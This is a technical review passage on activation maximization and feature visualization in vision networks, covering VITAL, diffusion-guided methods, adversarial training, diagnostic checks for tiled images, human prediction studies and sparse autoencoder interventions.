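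VITAL takes its targets from photographs, so it keeps repetition that is normal for the subject. For example, two of the channels most relevant to the pineapple class appear to respond to collections of fruit. Görgün and colleagues attribute this to the many training photographs that show fruit in groups.

However, sorting discards positions, so the loss would be the same if the activations in the table moved to different places. In this respect the method resembles texture synthesis. The loss limits how many heads appear, but a head and a tail could be in the wrong places without changing the distributions in their own channels. Only deeper channels that respond to both together can constrain their arrangement. In ResNet-50, matching only the early layers gave mainly colours and textures, while matching deeper layers too added shape and more fine noise.

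#### Weighting by relevance

The photographs that activate a neuron for birds' beaks may also contain a lot of grass. Channels for grass are then active in these reference images even though the neuron doesn't depend on them, so matching plain activations would put grass in the generated image.

Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score before sorting. They get the scores from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts at the target neuron, divides its activation among the units in the layer below according to how much each contributed, and repeats this for lower layers. If a beak channel and a grass channel both have an activation of 8, but their relevance scores are 1 and 0, the values to match become 8 and 0. The researchers use this weighting for inner neurons but normally not for class pictures.

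#### How recognisable the pictures are

Görgün and colleagues used CLIP, which compares images with text, to measure whether the pictures were recognisable. CLIP matched each picture to one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using descriptions such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. The table gives the percentage of pictures matched to the correct class. The real photographs are ones the network under study had classified correctly.

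| Pictures | Made from ResNet-50 | Made from ViT-L-16, a large transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 69.1% | 64.8% |
| VITAL | 66.6% | 68.2% |
| DeepInversion | 29.9% | Not available |
| MACO | 12.9% | 3.9% |
| Fourier method | 6.7% | 1.7% |

DeepInversion also uses statistics of a network's features, but it maximises the class score too. For the transformer, CLIP recognised VITAL pictures slightly more often than real photographs, perhaps because the VITAL pictures mainly show typical features of the class.

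The comparison may understate how well MACO can work. In Görgün and colleagues' tests, ResNet-50 correctly classified only 29% of the MACO pictures made from it. Fel and colleagues reported much higher rates for pictures from a related ResNet, even when other networks classified them. The two groups used different network versions and settings, so the exact gap between VITAL and MACO is uncertain, but Görgün and colleagues found that VITAL did better on all five networks they tested.

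They also asked 58 people to rate how well class pictures matched a given word, rate how well pictures of inner neurons matched reference patches, and describe class pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The researchers scored each description by its text similarity to the true class name, and VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 above those of MACO and DeepInversion.

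The free descriptions are the most convincing result because people didn't know the answer. The design of the second part favours VITAL, because VITAL's pictures imitate the activations of strongly activating patches and people judged them against patches of the same kind.

VITAL has trouble with complex spatial arrangements. People found its vacuum cleaner and ambulance from ResNet-50 hard to interpret, and its Persian cat had an unrealistic structure. With the transformer ViT-L-32, the scorpion and water snake were not clearly recognisable. Görgün and colleagues attribute some of the unrealistic structure to the loss of local detail in distribution matching. The sorted lists also don't include positions, which is probably part of the reason.

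#### How much the reference images supply

When the program makes a picture of a class, its loss has no term for the class logit. The class affects the picture only through the choice of reference photographs, so changing the final layer's weights would not change the picture. The network still determines which features the program matches, but the picture is better evidence of what the network's layers retain from photographs of a class than of what raises the score for that class.

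An experiment with relevance weighting on class pictures supports this reading. Without the weighting, the picture for agaric, a kind of mushroom, was easier to understand as a whole mushroom. With it, the picture showed only the cap and the colour of the spore print, which Görgün and colleagues think the network uses. They describe a trade-off between making a picture easy for people to interpret and keeping it faithful to the network's reasoning. At least in this example, some of the whole object came from the references rather than from the parts that mattered to the logit.

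Adding 20 photographs from other classes to the references lowered CLIP's accuracy from 66.6% to 47.3%, but ResNet-50 still classified 99.9% of the pictures correctly. A picture can therefore become much less recognisable without changing the network's classification. With references from outside the training set, CLIP's accuracy was 61.6%, so the method needs suitable photographs, but they don't have to be training photographs.

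The evidence is better for inner neurons, where relevance weighting ties the picture to the chosen neuron. Görgün and colleagues compared pictures of 90 neurons with the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. VITAL's pictures activated the neuron more than the photographs did in about 56% of comparisons, against 26% for MACO's. So VITAL's pictures resembled photographs and still activated the neurons strongly.

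### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. Some methods use such a model to explain another network by searching for a text prompt whose images excite the target. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that this limits the search to what a prompt can describe. Words may not adequately describe a feature that responds to an unusual curve or a mixture of surfaces.

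Their alternative, EnergyDPS, uses the target's activation directly. At each step, the program estimates what the finished image will look like and calculates the activation for that estimate. It then adjusts the noisy image in the direction that raises the activation. The method aims to draw images from the distribution

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of image $x$ under the diffusion model, $s(x)$ is the activation, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the guidance. With $\beta = 0$, the result is an ordinary image from the diffusion model.

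An invented example shows how this can produce a whole object instead of repeated parts. Suppose a picture of one bird gives an activation of 10 and a picture of scattered heads gives 12, but the diffusion model considers the single bird 1,000 times as likely. With weak guidance ($\beta = 1$), the bird is about 135 times as likely as the heads, so the method nearly always draws one bird, even though the unit responds more strongly to the heads. With stronger guidance ($\beta = 5$), the heads are about 22 times as likely as the bird.

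Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested the method on DINOv3, a vision network trained without labels. Their targets were 100 random features from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. They adjusted the methods to give similar activations, then showed sets of four images to four people and two AI models, who rated how clearly each set shared a meaning on a scale from 1 to 4. The human raters gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, a method that searches for prompts. The comparison of clarity is fair because the activations were similar, but four human raters are few, and clarity doesn't show that the object came from the network.

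In a further experiment, the researchers guided the images with both a feature's activation and a CLIP score for a fixed text. As they increased the influence of the text, the images came to show quite different things, but the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. A high activation therefore leaves much of an image's content open, and the other source of guidance determines the rest. A diffusion model could also do this, by adding content that makes the scene plausible.

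Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, need no outside generator because the model they study, Stable Diffusion 1.5, generates images itself. They strengthen one of its features while it generates an image, then start gradient ascent on the same feature from that image. Every run they tried without this starting image collapsed into fine noise.

For one sparse autoencoder feature, the optimised images clearly showed a human figure in two of the three conditions tested. The starting images were mostly plain grey-blue, so the figure is unlikely to have come from them. Optimising one ordinary channel gave a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and fur. These are selected examples, but they suggest that getting a coherent object can depend on separating the concepts mixed together in a channel, as well as on the image prior.

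### Training the classifier to resist small changes

Adversarial training changes the classifier and leaves the optimisation simple. A small, carefully chosen change to a photograph can make an ordinary network give a wrong answer. To prevent this, adversarial training finds the most harmful small change to each training photograph and trains the network on the altered version:

$$\min_\theta\; E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

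The inner step looks for the change $\delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that gives the highest error $\mathcal{L}$ for the correct class $y$. The outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that error.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks with and without adversarial training. They then used gradient ascent, with no smoothing or other image prior, to maximise features just before the final layer. The adversarially trained networks produced easily recognisable features, and each feature showed the same concept whether the run started from noise or from various photographs. The ordinary networks mostly produced images that looked meaningless or resembled the starting image.

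Because the architecture, training photographs and optimisation were the same, the difference must come from the trained weights. The runs from noise are one of the cleanest tests available because no generator or reference image could have supplied the content. These runs show that a classifier can contain enough information to produce recognisable content by itself.

Engstrom and colleagues also changed one photograph until its features matched those of another. The altered photograph often still looked like the original when they used an ordinary network, but it came to resemble the other photograph when they used an adversarially trained one. So networks with the same design can differ greatly in how closely their features correspond to visible content.

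Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues raised class scores in the same kind of network and got diverse, realistic images (*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, 2019). But each run started from random noise with the same average and correlations between pixels as real photographs of the class. These starting images contain class colours and a blurred layout, much like an average photograph, and the program could change them only by a limited amount. The experiment is therefore less clean evidence than Engstrom and colleagues' runs from noise.

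The network in Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet experiment was only 45% accurate, so realistic pictures don't require an especially accurate classifier. Adversarial training also doesn't guarantee that raising a classifier's score will change the object. One of their classifiers for horses and zebras relied on the background, and raising its score changed that instead of the animal.

Adversarial training doesn't remove the reward for extra copies either, because ResNet-50 still averages each channel before its final layer. Neither group counted copies. Their results are good evidence that the classifier's training affects how object-like the pictures are, but weaker evidence that it prevents repetition.

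The results also don't transfer to an ordinary ResNet-50. Adversarial training changes what the network learns, and Engstrom and colleagues describe it as a prior on the features. We can therefore learn little about an ordinary network that produces a tiled picture from a whole dog generated with an adversarially trained one. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) combines the two approaches by using an adversarially trained classifier to guide a diffusion model, which makes it even harder to tell which of the two an object came from.

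### The case for and against realistic priors

Görgün and colleagues share Fel and colleagues' objection to generators, but their own method takes detailed statistics from photographs of the chosen class, so avoiding a generator doesn't remove the problem.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues reply that older methods have priors too, only less obvious ones. Maximising $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$, an activation minus a penalty, is the same as finding the most probable image under

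$$\pi(x) \propto e^{s(x)}\,e^{-\lambda R(x)}.$$

The second factor acts as a prior. A total variation penalty, for example, treats smooth images as more probable. On this view, a tiled picture made with strong smoothing shows the network no more directly than a diffusion image does. On the same view, natural images are the best available reference, because people can inspect them and the network learned from them.

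Every picture depends on assumptions, but the assumptions differ in what they can add. Total variation can change the size of a motif and remove fine detail, but it contains no information about where a bird's legs belong. A diffusion model does contain that information, so it can supply the legs itself. This is a more serious problem than blurred feathers when testing whether a unit requires a complete bird.

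Fel and colleagues accept that realistic images don't necessarily explain a network well, and that an informative picture may have to depart from the frequencies found in natural images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favour plausible scenes and miss unnatural patterns that matter for the network's behaviour. For example, if ten ostrich heads without bodies raise a logit more than one complete ostrich does, a method that always draws the complete bird hides a real property of the network.

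## Deciding what a tiled image says about the unit

The unit, the objective and the optimisation settings can each produce the same rows of eyes or patches of fur. Anyone who can run the network can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time and measuring how the repeated pattern and the unit's response change.

### Seven checks on one picture

| Check | Result that points to the method | Result that points to the unit |
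|---|---|---|
| Calculate the receptive field | The copies are about one field apart, so each unit sees roughly one copy | Several copies fit inside one field, so the field's size doesn't explain them |
| Switch from the channel to the neuron objective | One motif or one larger object remains, so averaging produced the copies | Several copies remain inside the field, so a repeated pattern excites a single unit |
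| Double the width of the canvas | The distance between copies doubles in pixels, so the starting noise or an enlargement step sets it | The distance in pixels stays the same, so the filter sets it |
| Change the smoothing | The motif's width follows the setting | The motif's width hardly changes |
| Look at the real patches that excite the unit most | Each patch shows one whole object of the same kind | The patches show the same surface or small part on different objects |
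| Shuffle the parts of such a patch | The response falls sharply, so the arrangement matters and the tiled picture hides this | The response hardly changes, so the arrangement matters little |
| Generate several different pictures | The motif appears in only some of them, so it may be incidental | The motif appears in all of them |

Calculating the receptive field takes a minute of arithmetic. The tests with real patches and shuffling need photographs but no optimisation, and they deserve the most weight if the aim is to learn how the unit behaves on photographs.

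If a program selects real patches by ranking photographs on the channel's average activation, photographs full of the pattern come first, for the same reason that the channel objective fills the canvas with copies. To learn what one unit responds to, the program should instead rank photographs by the highest single activation in the channel and show the whole receptive field of the unit that produced it.

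The thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) contains the nearest published example of the canvas check, using InceptionV3's class outputs. With an input 3.5 times the usual size and five times as many steps, the pictures showed many colourful, detailed objects spread over a grey background. This fits the prediction that a larger canvas holds more copies, but the number of steps also changed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size.

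### A worked case from conv5_3

Suppose the channel picture for a filter in VGG-16's conv5_3 shows about thirty furry eyes on a 224-pixel canvas. Each eye is 34 pixels wide, and neighbouring eyes are about 40 pixels apart. The filter and its results are invented for illustration, and only the field sizes are real.

The full receptive field is 196 pixels wide and its measured influential part is about 104 pixels wide, so the canvas has room for one to five separate copies. Thirty copies are far more than the field's size can account for.

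The next run maximises only the unit in row 7, column 7 of the grid (counting from 0), whose receptive field runs from pixel 22 to pixel 217 in each direction. The random shifts should be at most 4 pixels, because larger shifts can encourage copies even when the objective is a single unit. The new picture has seven eyes near the middle of the field and little elsewhere. Averaging therefore explains why eyes covered the whole canvas, but it doesn't explain why the picture for one unit contains seven of them.

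On a 448-pixel canvas, the eyes stay 40 pixels apart and their number rises to about 125. The eyes are 30 pixels wide with weak smoothing and 38 with strong smoothing. They don't form a face under any of these settings.

The program then runs the network on a large set of photographs and crops the field around each photograph's highest activation. Seven of the nine best patches show dog or cat faces, one shows an owl, and one shows a fur collar with two dark buttons. The collar suggests that the unit doesn't need a face, but one example is weak evidence.

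Shuffling the quarters of the best patch, a dog's face, gives a direct test. Each quarter is about 98 pixels wide. The cuts should pass between the eyes, because cutting through an eye would damage the part as well as the arrangement. The cuts also create new edges that the unit may respond to, so a fair comparison needs an unshuffled version with the same thin grey lines. Swapping quarters can also move the eyes from the centre of the field to its corners, where pixels have little influence, so the program should record the highest response anywhere in the channel for every version.

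| Version of the patch | Highest response (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Original | 52 |
| Quarters in place, with grey lines | 49 |
| Quarters shuffled, with grey lines | 44 |
| Both eyes blurred | 17 |
| Equal area of fur blurred | 45 |

The shuffled face produces 90% of the response to the unshuffled version with lines, while blurring the eyes removes two thirds of the response to the original. If six varied pictures of the unit also all contain eyes, the unit is best described as responding to eyes in almost any arrangement. The tiled picture correctly showed eyes in a loose arrangement, although the channel objective exaggerated how many there were.

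If the neuron picture had instead shown one face and the shuffled patch had given a response of 12, the unit would need a face, and the same tiling would come from packing pieces of faces onto the canvas.

### Dog heads that turned out to be fur

*Feature Visualization* gives an example of how one picture can suggest too specific an object. The ordinary picture of channel 143 in GoogLeNet's block 4a contains eyes, and its edges curve only downwards, so the channel might seem to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then generated several pictures at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. The pictures mostly shared the texture of fur.

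Photographs that activated the channel broadly confirmed that it detects the texture of dog fur, even though the full receptive field in block 4a is 171 pixels wide and could hold a dog's head. One showed a spoon whose texture and colour were close enough to dog fur to activate the channel.

Varied pictures sometimes point to a kind of object rather than a texture. For a channel in block 5a, they showed several types of ball, so the channel responded to balls in general rather than only to the type in the ordinary picture. However, the term that makes the pictures differ sometimes adds unrelated details, such as the eyes Olah and colleagues mention. An eye in one of six pictures is therefore weak evidence that the unit responds to eyes.

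### What people can predict from these pictures

Olah and colleagues argue that optimised images are better than photographs at separating what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. In photographs, dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' fur, but an optimised image can contain either one alone. If they are right, people who have seen optimised images should be good at predicting how a unit will respond.

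Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. During each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one that activated a channel strongly and one that activated it weakly, and had to pick the strong one. For reference, the participant also saw nine examples that strongly activated the channel and nine that gave very low activations. These examples were either optimised pictures or other photographs.

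Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with optimised pictures and in 92% with photographs, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any examples, they did little better than guessing. In a second experiment, 23 people saw a single strongly activating example and chose correctly in 65% of trials with an optimised picture and in 73% with a photograph. Experts did no better than other people. Results were only slightly better for channels that looked easy to interpret, most of which Olah and colleagues had selected, than for random ones.

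The comparison may favour photographs, because the example photographs were the same kind of image as the test images. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to understand how units respond to natural images. That is fair for most uses, but testing on photographs makes the experiment a poor check of whether an optimised picture correctly shows what activates a unit most. The test photographs also came from the two extremes of activation, so the scores are close to an upper limit.

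Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, then tested the claim about causes. They took photographs that strongly activated a channel and made two copies of each, covering a different 90-by-90-pixel square in each copy. Participants chose the copy they thought still activated the channel more. This task is close to the question a tiled image raises, because participants must judge, for example, whether the unit needs the eye or the rest of the face. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for online participants and for the two first authors, who served as experts.

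| Examples shown | Online participants | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised pictures | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| A mixture of both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for one important square | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Optimised pictures helped people a little, but no more than photographs did. Without seeing any examples, people could have given 63% correct answers by always choosing the copy that left the main object most visible. People therefore learn little from a picture of repeated eyes about which part of a photograph matters. Covering or blurring a part and recording the activation is more reliable than guessing. However, the covering squares had a fixed size, so they could not isolate very small parts.

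Both experiments used pictures made with the channel objective, which averages activation across positions, so many of the pictures may have been filled with copies of the same pattern. Borowski and colleagues suggest testing single-neuron pictures in later work. People might predict a unit's responses better from those, or from pictures made with newer methods such as VITAL. VITAL's user study did not test this, because it asked for ratings and descriptions instead of predictions.

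The advantage of photographs extends beyond GoogLeNet. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the two-photograph task on 767 units from nine networks, and photographs helped more than optimised pictures in all nine. Optimised pictures were more useful for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, but photographs still did far better.

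They also made the task harder for two of the networks by taking the test photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy fell almost to chance with optimised pictures and also dropped sharply with photographs. The strongest examples of either kind therefore give only a partial account of a unit, and patches that activate it moderately are worth looking at too.

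### Whether the pictures and photographs use the same channels

A stronger objection is that a picture could accurately show what maximally activates a unit and still be irrelevant to how the network handles photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks in which this was certainly true.

They wired a small circuit into GoogLeNet. Take a unit $F$ that responds to feathers, a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts, and a classifier $E$ that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimised picture. With a large constant $k$, one can write the circuit as

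$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F - k(1-E)), \qquad A = B + C.$$

For a photograph, $E = 1$, so $B$ is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During activation maximisation, $E = 0$, so $C$ is zero and $A$ equals $D$. The output $A$ therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its optimised picture shows a doughnut. After the researchers did this for every unit in the last layer, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they used a different method to give all 512 channels of one layer nearly the same optimised picture without changing accuracy.

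The circuits in these experiments were inserted deliberately, so the experiments show only that the separation is possible. Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary GoogLeNet. They made a picture for each class, recorded its activations in every layer, and correlated them with the activations for photographs from the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The pictures scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where the activations for a picture of "cat" were about as similar to those for photographs of cats as the activations for a photograph of a pizza would be. Similarity rose only in the last third.

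This is good evidence against assuming that class pictures explain how the network recognises photographs. It doesn't directly test pictures of inner channels, and a low correlation doesn't show which difference between the pictures and photographs matters. A canvas packed with eyes activates an eye channel at far more positions than a photograph of one dog does, and its colours and contrast may also be unnatural.

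Optimised images often produce activations beyond the range that natural images produce. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), an optimised image activated the face area in a model of the human brain about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did. This does not mean that the image is four times as face-like.

In the theoretical part of their argument, Geirhos and colleagues asked how well a person could predict a unit's activation on other images from the two images that produce its minimum and maximum activations, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. Someone who always guesses the midpoint is never wrong by more than $(f_{\max} - f_{\min})/2$. They proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the two images guarantees a smaller error.

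For example, two hypothetical units both reach their maximum of 60 on the same canvas of tiled eyes and give 0 on plain grey. On a photograph of a single dog's face, the first gives 55 and the second gives 5. Their optimised pictures are identical, so you can only tell them apart by measuring their responses to photographs. The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, so it doesn't show that such pictures are usually misleading.

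Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always together with other evidence such as photographs from the dataset.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) offers a reply to the finding about ordinary networks. The method starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise and adds a penalty for moving away from its activations in an early layer:

$$\max_x \; E_\tau\big[f(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\lVert f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0))\rVert\big].$$

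Here $f$ is the target's activation, $f_\ell$ the activations of the early layer, $\tau$ a random crop with added noise, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. A moderate penalty exaggerates details already in the photograph, while no penalty lets the whole image change, much as in DeepDream. On a similar correlation test, the altered photographs were closer to photographs of the class than the class photographs were to one another.

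The same work tested whether people could predict responses to photographs that activate a feature for unusual reasons. They were right in 58.4% of trials with altered photographs, 55.9% with the feature's strongest photographs and 50.3% with no help. Each average has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so this is only weak evidence that altered photographs help more than ordinary ones. Maximising the school bus score from a photograph of an iguana adds features of a bus that the network never detected in the iguana. The method needs a separate map of which areas mattered in the original photograph.

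Real photographs can also mislead if someone has deliberately altered the network. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023), further training of AlexNet replaced all the strongest photographs for a conv5 channel with photographs of goldfish, while the channel's optimised picture hardly changed. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) describes an attack that changes both the photographs and the optimised picture. Inspecting the network's structure could easily reveal an added circuit, but *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) shows how to alter optimised pictures by changing only the weights. These attacks matter to someone auditing another organisation's network, but they are unlikely to explain a tiled picture from an ordinary copy of VGG-16.

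### Real patches and interventions in 2025 and 2026

Recent vision research often studies sparse autoencoder features instead of single channels, and usually interprets a feature from the photographs or patches that activate it most. Researchers still use activation maximisation alongside these images. *Probing the Probes* (2025), for example, uses both to examine directions that represent concepts such as "car" or "building".

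Real patches avoid several causes of tiling because they aren't optimised to raise the activation. Optimisation can't add copies of a head, and smoothing settings can't change its size. But real patches can't show a pattern that never occurs in the dataset, and they don't separate features that always occur together. Nine photographs of dogs are equally consistent with a unit that detects fur, eyes or whole heads.

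Automatic scores can also fail to show which part of an image activates a feature. The Monosemanticity Score, which *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses as its main measure, rates how similar a feature's strongest images are. A feature whose nine strongest images all show dogs would score well, whichever part of the dog activated it.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, instead tested features by predicting their activations. They cut photographs into a 4 by 4 grid and had one model describe each square. A language model then received the descriptions and the feature's activations for five of the photographs that activated it most strongly, and wrote an explanation of the feature. It used this explanation to predict the activations in five other strongly activating photographs and five random ones. The score is the correlation between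 predicted and true activations.

Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. It did not correlate strongly with the Monosemanticity Score or the other usual measures. In a survey of 16 people covering two features, the model's scores correlated with people's scores at 0.62, but this estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 14 images. Describing each square separately probably suits features for surfaces and small parts better than features that depend on how parts are arranged across several squares.

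Interventions can separate the effects of things that occur together. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, to recognise aircraft, then trained an autoencoder on the network's last 7 by 7 grid. For each of eight features, Sharma took the 50 grid squares with the highest activations and blurred the matching part of each photograph. The table gives the average fall in the feature's activation and in the score for the correct aircraft.

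| Area blurred | Fall in feature activation | Fall in class score |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen square | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| A random square | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| The chosen square and its neighbours | 1.58 | 4.50 |
| A random square and its neighbours | 0.29 | 1.07 |

The surroundings clearly contributed to the activation, so a crop of one grid square shows too little of what activates a feature. Many features responded to more than one thing, such as landing gear and nearby parts of the engine. Removing a feature from the whole grid lowered the class score by only 0.10 on average and never changed the network's answer. An area that activates a feature can therefore matter a lot to the network even if that one feature has little effect.

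One can also strengthen a feature and see what changes. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave a vision network a blank white image, activated one feature, and had an attached language model describe the image. Because the image was blank, the description could not come from a background that usually appears with the feature. But the description does depend on what the language model can put into words.

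Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, turn the altered activations back into an image. If $h$ is the list of activations for one image patch, $z_k$ the strength of feature $k$, and $w_k$ the direction that the autoencoder gives it, the new activations are

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z_k\,w_k .$$

Setting $\gamma$ above 1 strengthens the feature, and setting it to 0 removes it. A separate decoder then draws the result. For one feature, the photographs that activated it most showed birds with pale tails, but the birds were also in similar poses and often in flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which suggested that the feature responded to the tail's colour.

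The benefit was measured by how often an AI model, given evidence about a feature, correctly chose which of two similar photographs activated that feature more. The test used 1,000 features per dataset, and the table gives the percentage of correct choices for features of DINOv3.

| Evidence | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Strongest photographs | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
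| Strongest photographs and altered images | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Strongest and weakest photographs | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Adding weakly activating photographs helped more than adding altered images, and it takes almost no effort. Someone interpreting a tiled image can likewise compare the unit's strongest patches with similar patches that barely activate it. If furry animals without visible eyes give low activations, fur alone isn't enough to activate the unit strongly.

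The altered images are less direct evidence than they seem. When Gu and colleagues checked features of single patches, the feature's activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The decoder has also learned to produce plausible images, so the shape of a complete head in its output may come from the decoder, as it may with an image generator.
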